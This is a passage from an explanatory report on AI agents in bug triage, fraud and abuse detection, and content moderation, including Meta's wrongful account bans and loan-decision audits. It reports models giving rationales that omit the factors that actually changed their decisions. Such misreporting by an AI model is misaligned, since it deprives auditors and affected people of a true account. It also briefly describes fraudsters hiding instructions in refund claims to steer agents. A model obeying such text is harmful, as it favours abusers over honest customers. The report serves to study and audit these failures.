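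The best staged pipeline, which used Gemini 3 Flash, reached 82.7% accuracy. It beat the best single prompt with any model by 1.2 percentage points, or about five of the 428 reports. Compared with its own best single prompt, Gemini 3 Flash improved by 4 points, from 78.7%, while DeepSeek R1 got slightly worse. The researchers designed the pipeline after studying errors on those same reports, so the gains may not carry over to others. They also tried the pipeline on 30 new reports, where accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 93.3% depending on the model, but they give no single-prompt scores on those reports for comparison.

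With five of the six models, the re-check overturned only four to eight dismissals. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it overturned 65, of which 34 were real bugs and 31 were not. A re-check that is wrong almost as often as it is right mostly shifts the burden of errors from the people who report bugs to the developers. The published rates imply that the best pipeline still dismissed 21 of the 214 real bugs and accepted 35 of the 214 non-bugs.

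Deciding whether a bug existed was harder than locating its origin. Depending on the model, the pipeline made the first decision correctly on 78.5% to 87.1% of reports and the second on 86.4% to 90.7%. The second range is a little inflated because it covers only real bugs that the pipeline had already recognised as bugs, which excludes the outside-cause bugs that looked least like bugs. Still, given the missing-specification problem, the first decision should be harder. An error message or a version number can show where a failure began, but the discussion may contain nothing about what the owners had intended.

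### Reasons that accompanied right and wrong answers

The models also wrote rationales, and Gupta and colleagues analysed 7,704 of them, one for each combination of report, model and prompt. Two of the researchers read 20 outputs and wrote a questionnaire about how a rationale handles evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro then applied the questionnaire to all 7,704 rationales.

| Feature of the rationale | Among wrong answers | Among correct answers |
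|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the conclusion | 40.8% | 5.4% |
| Reasons from the evidence | 41.6% | 91.4% |
| Ignores contrary evidence | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Dismisses contrary evidence without support | 29.1% | 1.1% |
| No contrary evidence present | 4.3% | 63.4% |

These differences are striking, but the coding model probably had access to the correct answers. The records contained the correct label, and one questionnaire item asks whether the rationale reached that label and then abandoned it. Answering this requires knowing the label. The researchers do not explicitly say that the coding model saw the label. If it did, this may have biased its coding against the rationales for wrong answers.

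Knowing the label would also affect the search for contrary evidence. A coder who knows that an answer is wrong will nearly always find some, and the last row of the table is consistent with that. Fewer rationales for correct answers could therefore be counted as ignoring contrary evidence. Among the rationales where the coding model found such evidence, 32% of those for wrong answers ignored it, compared with 16% of those for correct answers. This restriction reduces the difference from more than fivefold to twofold.

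The model that coded the rationales was also one of the six that wrote them. Its codes matched human codes more than 90% of the time, but the researchers checked only 20 records, from the same two rounds of inspection that had produced the questionnaire.

The second row may matter most to a team that reads an agent's reasons before closing a report. About two in five wrong answers came with a rationale that moved from evidence to conclusion in the proper order, so a reader who checked only the form of the reasoning would have accepted them. When models dismissed a bug whose cause lay outside the package, 27.1% of the rationales showed the model reaching the correct label and then abandoning it. Typically the model recognised the failure as real, then decided it was not a bug because the package had not caused it. A maintainer could catch that error by reading the rationale to the end. Gupta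 and colleagues treat the rationales as a record of how a model presents its answer, and leave open whether they reveal what produced it.

### From closed reports to fresh ones

The models in this study had help that a triage agent (one that sorts incoming reports) would not have. They read each report with its complete discussion, and the researchers repeated the maintainers' comments in a separate section so that they stood out. If a maintainer had written "this works as designed", the model had already been given much of the answer. A model that reads a report on the day it arrives would probably do worse.

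In other ways the test was harder than real triage. The models could not see the linked code changes that the annotators could consult, and they could not run code or refer a case to a person. A referral would have been the right answer for reports that the annotators found too unclear to classify, but the researchers had removed those.

In *IssueLighter*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on reports as users first submitted them. The agent receives each report's title, text and date, and works in a sealed environment that holds the project's source code. For a suspected bug, it first tries to reproduce the failure in the version the user had, then checks whether a later version fixed it. If the failure persists, the agent compares the program's behaviour with the documentation to decide whether the user found a defect or misunderstood what the program should do. It can run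 up to nine rounds of commands before it must decide.

The test set contained 442 reports from three widely used Python projects: pandas, scikit-learn and mypy. The agent was right on 96.2% of them with OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, compared with 78.5% when the same model only read the text. The published rates work out to 3 of the 224 valid reports dismissed by the agent and 16 by the text-only version. The agent's accuracy was 88.0% and 85.3% with two other models. A check with GPT-5 took about two minutes and cost under five cents.

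GPT-5's accuracy fell to 76.5% when Ran and colleagues took away the instructions for each type of report and the list of 13 reasons why a report may be invalid, even though it could still execute commands. The researchers had compiled the list from invalid reports in the same collection that they used for the test, so the agent may do less well on projects whose users make different mistakes. An agent can also compare the behaviour of pandas and scikit-learn with their extensive documentation, which many smaller projects lack.

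The most common reason reports were invalid was "user misunderstanding", which accounted for 97 of the 257. This category includes behaviour that the developers intended. The annotators counted a report as valid if the maintainers acknowledged its main claim, so the 96.2% figure measures agreement with the maintainers. If the documentation didn't cover a behaviour and a maintainer decided on the spot that it was intended, that decision became the correct answer in the experiment.

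Maintainers can also change their minds. Ran and colleagues used the agent's reasons to challenge the maintainers' original decisions in four disputed cases, and report that the maintainers accepted all four challenges. Four hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how often maintainers err, but they show that some of the decisions behind the "correct" answers did not hold up on review, and that an agent's evidence can help a person contest a decision.

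The two research groups also disagree about what a valid report is. Ran and colleagues count a problem that stems from a third-party project as "misplaced" and therefore invalid, while Gupta and colleagues count many such problems as real bugs with an outside cause. Dismissing the same report could therefore be correct in one study and wrong in the other. A team has to choose a definition before it measures how often its agent wrongly dismisses reports, because that choice determines the right answer for the class of bugs that the npm models most often got wrong.

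### Pressure to dismiss

Maintainers have good reasons to want fewer reports. Ran and colleagues describe a growing influx of machine-written reports that look plausible and take substantial manual work to check, though many prove invalid or useless. They cite a study of deep-learning compilers in which 41.7% of reports were false alarms, and these took about as long to handle as the real ones. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026), which presents a triage tool for the firmware project EDK II, mentions reports that people in that community wrote with a language model without disclosing it. These reports contained technical errors and damaged the maintainers' trust in the issue tracker.

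The influx of machine-written bug reports makes an agent that only reads text less useful, because a fluent, well-organised report is no longer evidence that anyone observed a failure. An agent that runs the code can reject an invented crash. It has a harder time with a machine-written complaint about something the program really does, such as dropping empty rows, because it must work out whether the owners intended that behaviour.

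A team under pressure to clear its backlog may also be tempted to let the agent dismiss reports alone. Torun, Demircan and colleagues (2026), in *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era*, propose a system in which agents automatically decide whether a report is valid. Developers would review the agents' patches for valid bugs, while agents would dismiss invalid reports or suggest a fix that needs no code change. Their proposal is for future practice. The experiments by Gupta, Ran and Siavash and their respective colleagues all used reports that people had already closed, and none measured how many valid reports an agent would turn away in a live project or a security programme, where a wrong dismissal could leave a vulnerability open.

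A model can classify bug reports with high accuracy and still miss most of the invalid ones. Siavash and colleagues tested ten models on 75 reports, only 4 of which were invalid. Their prompt listed "behavior working as designed" among the grounds for calling a report invalid, and instructed the model to treat doubtful reports as valid. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found one of the four invalid reports on average and reached an accuracy of 94.7%, the same as a program that accepted every report.

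The instruction to accept doubtful reports protects users, but it leaves maintainers with almost as many reports to read as before. A stricter instruction would leave them fewer, but the agent would also dismiss more reports of real bugs. Siavash and colleagues discovered three of the four invalid reports only by checking what the models had flagged. A team that checks only the reports its agent flags as invalid will find wrong dismissals but miss the non-bugs the agent accepted. If it reads only the accepted reports, it will miss the wrong dismissals instead.

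### A component wrongly labelled as broken

Roy's system did make triage decisions on software in use. One of his two products, Edge, uses at least 46 components to look for noteworthy events in cryptocurrency markets. A language-model agent tests these components, decides which are faulty and writes tickets, and other steps in the cycle carry out the repairs. In the 131st iteration, the agent labelled a component called DevActivityAgent "non-functional", but it reversed that decision in the next iteration. The component had a working connection to the code-hosting site GitHub, but needed data from earlier runs as a baseline before it could report anything.

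The mistake is understandable because a component can be silent for several reasons. In one of Roy's examples, a component was silent because there were no votes for it to track. In another, the developers had retired the component and deliberately changed it to return nothing. A test that records only "no output" cannot distinguish these cases from a fault. The agent also needs to know what the component is supposed to do under the test conditions. In an earlier version of the system, the quality check made a similar mistake by counting claims it could not verify as failures.

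The system is not supposed to select components for further testing if they are on its exclusion list, which is for components it considers dead. It should add a component that only looks suspicious after at least two confirmations. DevActivityAgent was never added, so the agent could examine it again and find the error. If the first label had been enough to exclude the component, its later, normal output might have gone unnoticed.

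Much like an excluded component, a closed bug report gets a second look only if the reporter objects or someone samples the dismissed reports. In Edge, the second look came quickly because an iteration took about 45 minutes on average. Roy, who developed the method, is the only source for this episode. He reports that 18 components were non-functional and managed through the exclusion list, but not how many of them an independent engineer would have excluded.

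## Customer and account abuse: inferring intent from behaviour

When a company suspects a customer of abuse, an agent has to infer her intent from what she ordered, claimed, paid and wrote. Only she knows what she intended, and asking her doesn't settle the question because a dishonest customer will tell the same story as an honest one. Bug reports are easier in this respect, since a program's owners can say what they want it to do.

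"Abuse" covers several problems. In payment fraud, somebody pays with someone else's card or account, so the company mainly has to find out who made the payment. In refund abuse, the company knows who made the claim but not whether it is true. In a breach of the terms of service, the company may have the behaviour on record but still have to decide whether the rule covers it and whether the customer acted deliberately.

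### From the first signal to the appeal

| Step | Refund abuse | Payment fraud | Breach of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Six refunds in two months | A purchase 500 miles from the cardholder's home | A log-in from a new place, a new password and an edited profile |
| Gathering evidence | Courier scans, photos of the damage, number of orders | Where and how the cardholder usually shops | Devices used, earlier log-ins, recent posts |
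| Reading the policy | Does a claim without a photo count? | Does the policy cover a card lent to a relative? | Is an owner responsible for what a hijacker posts? |
| Inferring intent | Is she lying or unlucky? | Did the cardholder make the purchase? | Did the owner do this, and knowingly? |
| Sanction | Ask for proof, refuse the refund or close the account | Block the payment or the card | Remove a post, restrict the account or ban it |
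| Appeal | The courier admits losing the parcels | The cardholder confirms the purchase | The owner shows that someone took over the account |

The signal usually comes from conventional software. According to *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025), most banks and card networks use rules or predictive models to select transactions for a fraud analyst. They also have analysts review some random transactions, because existing models can miss new kinds of fraud.

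The log-in in the table comes from an announcement by Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta says its AI stopped an account takeover by detecting three changes that each look harmless to a human reviewer. The combination is suspicious, but a traveller who has lost her phone might also log in from a hotel, change her password and update her profile. A false alarm would delay her by a few minutes if Meta only locked the account until she proved her identity, but she could lose her business if Meta banned the account.

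### Six refunds, two explanations

The online shop's customer claimed for four damaged items and two missing parcels. This record could come from a dishonest customer who reported intact goods as broken and falsely denied receiving deliveries, or from an honest one who lives on a careless courier's route and buys glassware that the shop packs badly.

The shop should first check how many orders the customer placed. If 5% of its parcels arrive broken or not at all, a customer with 90 orders in two months can expect four or five problems, and six would not be unusual. A customer with eight orders can expect fewer than one.

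A delivery scan or doorstep photo may show that the missing parcels reached her address, though a thief could still have taken them. If three neighbours also lost parcels that week, the courier becomes the more likely culprit. The shop could ask her to return the damaged goods. If her photo of a broken vase also appears in a claim from another account, bad luck is unlikely to explain her claims. A missing photo is harder to interpret, because she may have nothing broken to show or the claim form may not have asked for one.

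Much of this evidence lies outside the customer's own record. An agent that can search only the shop's customer database will find that she claims far more refunds than average, which is true whether she is abusing the refund policy or has had bad luck. It can't find out that her neighbours' parcels were also lost, so designers who want it to consider bad luck need to give it access to that kind of evidence.

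The shop can also choose a response that works under either explanation. It could require a signature for her next delivery and a photo with her next claim. These checks would make lying harder without inconveniencing an honest customer much. They would also give the shop new evidence, which it would not get if it closed the account.

### Why most flagged customers can be innocent

Suppose 0.5% of a company's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and its detection system catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they are plausible for a good system.

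The system flags 4,750 of the 5,000 abusers and 1% of the 995,000 honest customers, or 9,950 people, so 68% of the 14,700 flagged customers are innocent. As with the bug reports, overall accuracy is misleading. The system classifies 99% of all customers correctly, but one that flagged nobody would classify 99.5% correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate of abuse. If 5% of the accounts were abusive, only 17% of the flagged customers would be innocent. If the company tested the system on a sample with equal numbers of abusers and honest customers, about 1% of the flags would be wrong. A vendor could truthfully report that 1% to a company where abuse is so rare that most flags would be wrong.

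A second stage can greatly improve the results. Suppose a human or software reviewer examines every flagged account, confirms 90% of the abusers and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest customers. The reviewer's 5% error rate is higher than the first system's 1%, but it applies to only 9,950 honest customers instead of 995,000.

| Process | Abusers sanctioned | Honest customers sanctioned | Innocent share of those sanctioned |
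|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 5% of honest customers | 4,275 | 498 | 10% |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 50% of honest customers | 4,275 | 4,975 | 54% |

The last row shows what can happen if the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes, as models often did when they re-checked their own answers on bug reports. To avoid this, the second stage needs different information, such as the courier's records. Adding a second stage also means that the company lets another 475 abusers go, and the review takes 2,450 hours at ten minutes a case.

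The same arithmetic applies to the customer with six refunds. Suppose that 20% of abusers and only 0.2% of honest customers have a record like hers. Then 1,000 abusers and 1,990 honest customers have such a record, so she is probably honest even though it is a hundred times more common among abusers. Now suppose the agent finds that her neighbours lost parcels too, and that this is true for half of the honest customers with such a record but only 5% of the abusers. That leaves 995 honest customers and 50 abusers, so the chance that she is an abuser falls from 33% to about 5%.

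Replacing a model can change the rate of false flags even if the policy stays the same. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many texts as abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few. All four models are old, and the study concerned language, not refunds. But each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts, so a company that replaces its model should measure false flags and missed abuse again.

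### What the research on fraud agents measures

To do this arithmetic for its own agent, a company needs measured error rates and needs to know whether it can trust the agent's stated confidence. Published research offers little help. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, July 2026) surveyed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. Of the 18 on fraud and investigation, none gave evidence of calibration, a clean figure for latency (the time each decision takes) or a dollar cost per decision.

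The lack of calibration evidence matters most when an agent wrongly acts against a customer. A company might let an agent close accounts when it is at least 99% confident and refer other cases to a person. If the agent is right in only 80% of the cases it handles alone, one in five closures will be wrong, and nobody will have reviewed them.

Gabani counted strictly, and did not accept the running time of a whole batch as latency or the amount of text a model processed as cost. He worked alone and searched specifically for fairness audits and production systems in moderation, but not for cost figures in fraud. The survey's collection closed in May 2026, and a check in July found newer papers with calibration results and, for payment disputes, an explicit time limit. The survey therefore shows a gap in what researchers had published. Companies may well have measured more than they disclose,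 since they may withhold details that would help fraudsters.

The evidence on agents that carry out investigations comes mainly from three systems, which Gabani considers too few for broad conclusions. One of them, Co-Investigator AI, drafts narratives for anti-money-laundering reports. The other two show how differently such agents can work.

Shuster and colleagues built the Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA), which Gabani discusses under its earlier name, FAA. It investigates suspicious card payments using several agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. An orchestrator plans each step, a coding agent writes and runs programs that search the transaction database, and a vision agent interprets the resulting charts. For a purchase 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the orchestrator might request a map of the past week's purchases. If the map shows one cluster near home and another near the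 suspicious purchase, the orchestrator investigates both places further.

The orchestrator stops when it predicts that no further line of inquiry would change its assessment. Another agent then writes up everything and selects the most important evidence for a shorter report. A "detective" agent uses that report to decide whether the payment was fraudulent. This saves the analyst time, but an early mistake can end the investigation too soon. If the report leaves out evidence that would have cleared the cardholder, neither the detective agent nor an analyst who relies on the report will see it.

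On two datasets, a classifier given only these reports reached an F1 score of 98% to 99%. Shuster and colleagues also used FIA as a second stage after a conventional detection model. FIA investigated 1,500 of the model's least certain cases, out of about half a million transactions, and the overall F1 score rose by 8.7% to 8.8%. Limiting FIA to uncertain cases is sensible because it is expensive to run. But this would not help an honest cardholder whom the first model had wrongly flagged with high confidence, because FIA would not investigate her case.

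*CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto et al., 2025) describes a system that Google deployed in its payment app in India. One agent interviews people who report a scam, because much of the deception happens in messages and calls that the payment company never sees. It asks how the scammer made contact and what they promised. A second agent turns the conversation into structured data, including whether the user was scammed and how, which human reviewers and risk models then use. Both agents run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model.

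In a sample of 3,000 live conversations, the second agent agreed with human reviewers 83.8% of the time on whether the user had been scammed and 75.1% of the time on the type of scam. The first figure amounts to nearly 490 disagreements. That figure does not show how many were missed scams and how many were false alarms, and only a false alarm could count against an innocent recipient.

The paper's abstract states that Google observed a 21% increase in the volume of enforcement against scams, but the results section projects a 21% increase in recall, the share of scams that Google detects. Higher recall means that Google catches more real scams, while a higher volume of enforcement could include more mistakes. Neither figure measures how many honest recipients the extra enforcement affected.

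Fraudsters can also hide instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a refund claim. Gabani cites a 2026 competition in which participants tried this on 13 leading models. All were vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Even a 0.5% success rate may be worthwhile for someone who controls hundreds of accounts. Honest customers gain nothing from this weakness, so the errors it causes favour the people the agent is meant to catch.

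### Meta gives AI more enforcement decisions

In March 2026, Meta announced plans to deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its content rules over the next few years, once they consistently outperform its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta would rely less on outside contractors but keep people in a key role for the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

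The company also reported that, in early tests, the new systems found twice as much content that broke its rules on adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on New York Times reporting, Camille Hanson learned in March that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected it and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She got them back only after the Times intervened.

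In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, a Chicago teacher says Meta denied his appeal within minutes, which convinced him that no person had read it. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a young woman who used Instagram to share pictures of her dogs. Meta banned her for child exploitation, then admitted "We got this wrong" and apologised after the broadcaster became involved.

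More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations and human review of appeals. These reports cannot show how common wrongful bans are, because people who deserved their bans also complain and journalists choose the most striking cases. Users also cannot tell whether a language model, older software or a person made the decision. But Meta reversed some of the bans after journalists asked about them, so at least those bans were wrong.

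Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says these older tools were also AI. If so, comparing the new tools with human staff does not answer the complaint, because the people who lost those accounts would want to know how the new tools compare with the old ones.

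### Why the 13% claim cannot be checked

Users can't interpret a relative figure without knowing the underlying error rate. Making 13% fewer mistakes than human staff means an error rate of 8.7% if staff are wrong in 10% of their decisions, but 0.87% if they are wrong in 1%. It is also unclear whether a "mistake" is a wrongful ban, a wrongly removed post or a missed violation. If the human staff received the harder cases, the comparison would overstate the software's advantage.

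If the tools made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but took twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes would rise by 74%. Conversely, Social Media Today pointed out, about Meta's earlier claims of progress, that a platform that removes much less content will naturally make fewer wrongful removals.

Meta publishes one absolute measure of wrongful removals. Its *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed content that broke the rules. Reviewers label samples of removed content, and sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong.

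Meta also reports its errors as a share of all content, which makes them look much smaller. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced that quarter. This is compatible with a precision of about 90%, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content and about one removal in ten would have been wrong. For every 100 billion posts, the figure would still allow almost 100 million wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

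Neither percentage gives the error rate for account bans, since both concern pieces of content. They are also averages over many kinds of violation. Suppose 99,000 removals are for common violations and 92% of them are correct, while another 1,000 are for child exploitation and only 30% of those are correct. Overall precision would be 91.4%, even though 70% of the accusations of child exploitation were false.

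An error rate for all banned accounts could mislead too, because so many of them are fake. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. If, hypothetically, it had also wrongly banned a million real people that quarter, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the total. A useful error rate would cover established accounts that people run themselves, with separate figures for each rule allegedly broken.

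### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its content decisions. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, issued on 4 June 2026, was the board's first ruling on the permanent disabling of an account. It concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board upheld the ban and found no sign that the threats were figurative.

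Meta had first made the opposite error by failing to review either threat promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, it removed a post that insulted her but did not deal with the threats. It found them on the second review and disabled the account. Experts inside the company made that decision, so the case is not evidence of how accurately AI bans people. Meta also selected the case itself, and it was a comparatively clear one.

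The board criticised how Meta reaches such decisions. Meta can ban an account through a system of strikes, in which repeated violations bring growing penalties, or through a "one and done" ban for a single egregious violation. Meta's pages do not clearly distinguish an "egregious" violation from a "severe" strike, and they contradict each other on whether a 30-day restriction follows five strikes or ten. On Instagram, the only temporary penalty was a ban on live broadcasts. Meta had imposed it on this user ten times, though he had made his threats in ordinary posts.

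For egregious violations, reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The board finds this too open-ended, because different reviewers could reach different outcomes on the same facts. It also warns that overly detailed guidance can produce a "robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm. An agent given only Meta's published rules would have to fill the same gaps, for far more accounts than any human reviewer handles.

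The board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or believed the reason was wrong. It considers an appeal ineffective if the company runs the case through the same automated process again. It wants companies to let users submit written reasons and to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially for "one and done" bans. Because the case was a pilot, the board issued these as principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta.

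In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, trust-and-safety practitioners Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues say platforms should ideally require human review before permanently banning an established account run by a person. They exempt new and automated accounts because a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, far more than people could review. A company could temporarily restrict an account during the review. They also want platforms to publish the AI's errors and the share of decisions reversed, though a reversal rate covers only users who managed to appeal.

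Platforms would need to count these errors carefully, because a wrongful ban can lead to a second ban that is correct under the rules. Some of the people who wrote to the board had opened a new account after their ban, then lost that one too for breaking the rule against coming back. If the first ban was wrong, statistics that treated the two bans separately would record one error and one correct decision, and the customer's file would now contain a real violation.

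## Written reasons that do not show why the decision was made

An auditor reviewing a refused loan will usually start with the agent's rationale, which may be the only account of how the agent got from the documents to the refusal. The rationale can contain a factual error, misapply the policy or give facts the wrong weight. It can also be a sound argument that did not produce the decision, in which case the auditor will find nothing wrong with the text.

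### One refusal, three faults

Suppose the lender refuses the freelance translator. Her debt payments of €1,100 a month would take up 35% of her income on the two-year average and 42% on the twelve-month average. The limit is 40%, and the lender's policy permits either average. The policy treats self-employed income as stable unless the yearly total has fallen by more than a third, and hers fell by 28%, from €43,200 to €31,200. The file also contains an old note in which the lender's call centre described her as "pushy on the phone".

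| Fault | Reason the agent gives | What is wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | "Income was below €500 in four of the last twelve months" | Her worst month brought in €800 | The bank statements |
| Misapplied policy | "Monthly income ranged from €800 to €6,500, so it is not stable" | The policy compares yearly totals | The policy |
| Unfaithful rationale | "Debt payments would take up 42% of income, above the 40% limit" | The agent used the shorter period because of the call-centre note | The agent's decisions on altered copies of the file |

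A reader with the bank statements can quickly catch the false fact. Catching the misapplied policy takes more knowledge, and the error is clear only because the policy defines stability. If the policy required "stable income" without defining it, the reader could disagree with the weight the agent gave to the monthly swings but could hardly prove the agent wrong.

A reader cannot tell from the file that the rationale is unfaithful. The ratio is correct and the policy permits the twelve-month average. The reader may see the note about the phone call but has no reason to connect it with the choice of period. The refusal may even be defensible, since the lender is free to refuse at 42%. The objection is that another translator with identical accounts and no such note would have got the loan.

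A rationale can be unfaithful in this way even if the model did not set out to deceive anyone.

### Testing a rationale on altered files

A tester can check whether a stated reason mattered by changing the factor the rationale cites and seeing whether the decision changes. To look for unstated reasons, the tester can add or remove something that should make no difference and, if the decision changes, check whether the rationale mentions it.

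Both tests would work on the translator's file. The auditor makes one copy with debt payments of €900, which is 35% of her income even on the shorter period, and another without the call-centre note. The agent should decide each version many times, because its decision may vary by chance. If it refuses the original 18 times out of 20 and the copy without the note 5 times out of 20, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

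| Change to the file | Agent's usual decision | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lower debt payments | Approves | The ratio mattered, perhaps along with other factors |
| Lower debt payments | Refuses for a new reason | The ratio alone did not decide the case |
| No note | Refuses as before | The note did not decide this case |
| No note | Approves, and the original rationale ignored the note | The rationale left out a factor that changed the decision |
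| No note | Approves, and the original rationale cited the note | The rationale was faithful on this point, and the lender can see the bad reason |

If the note made the agent choose the shorter period, either change would lead to approval. Lowering the debt payments would bring the ratio under the limit, and removing the note would make the agent use the two-year average, which puts the ratio at 35%. An auditor who changed only the debt payments would conclude that the stated reason was the real one.

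Larger models do better when the test concerns a factor they cite. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the edits that models gave as explanations changed the models' own predictions. The share of edits that did so rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But this result is weak evidence about factors that a model leaves out of its explanation.

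Other tests examine the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe tests that alter the chain of thought to see whether performance drops, and tests that reword it to see whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Davies and Bearman stress that no single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning.

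### Experiments with planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues established the method of planting a factor in a prompt. They added features that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing that answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured answer, but their reasoning did not mention the added features.

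Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, though both models are now old. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still omit what changed the answer.

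Young used the same types of hint on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 498 questions. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. His keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that files only the final answers would lose most of them. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

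*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to counting omissions, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might work through most of a problem as its written reasoning describes, then use the hint to settle a remaining doubt. But the factor that settled the doubt may be the one that matters most for an audit. In the translator's case, that factor is the only difference between her and an applicant who got the loan.

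Agents usually find such factors in documents they retrieve, and they seem to be less open about factors found there. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as refugee resettlement, and supplied identical information about the user's views either at the end of the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When the answer followed the user's views, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring the answer if the information had come through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

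The models were also less open when they had to infer the views from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them more open. The questions were matters of opinion, and another language model judged the reasoning, so the figures may not apply to loans. But the models disclosed least when they retrieved a raw document with a tool, which is how a loan agent would come across the words "pushy on the phone".

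### Ordinary questions and loan files

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions whose correct answers cannot both be yes, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A.

Asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no and gave the reason that the two are in different hemispheres. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no 63% of the time. One of those answers gave the reason that "south of" means little between places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations might find it convincing.

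The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers concede that question order may affect which facts a model recalls, though they found signs of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began. All of these models are old, and the newer reasoning models among them did well. But the questions had right answers, and a judgement call leaves a model more room to switch arguments.

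Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unstated factors in language models' decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One model read sample applications and proposed factors that might affect a decision, such as tone. For each factor, a program then produced two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and seven models made a decision on both versions. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models' reasoning mentioned it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

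Two Gemma 3 models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, mostly without giving tone as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude refused one, saying the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An auditor with only one of the two files would have read a conventional underwriting argument. When a change of religion changed the decision, Claude cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

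This method can only find factors that the first model proposes. The researchers had to discard 42% of the proposed factors, typically because the rewritten applications differed in other ways too. A factor that remains may be legitimate, and a shift of a few points leaves most decisions unchanged. The models decided each version only once, so a difference in outcome within a single pair could be due to chance.

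### Explanations of credit scores

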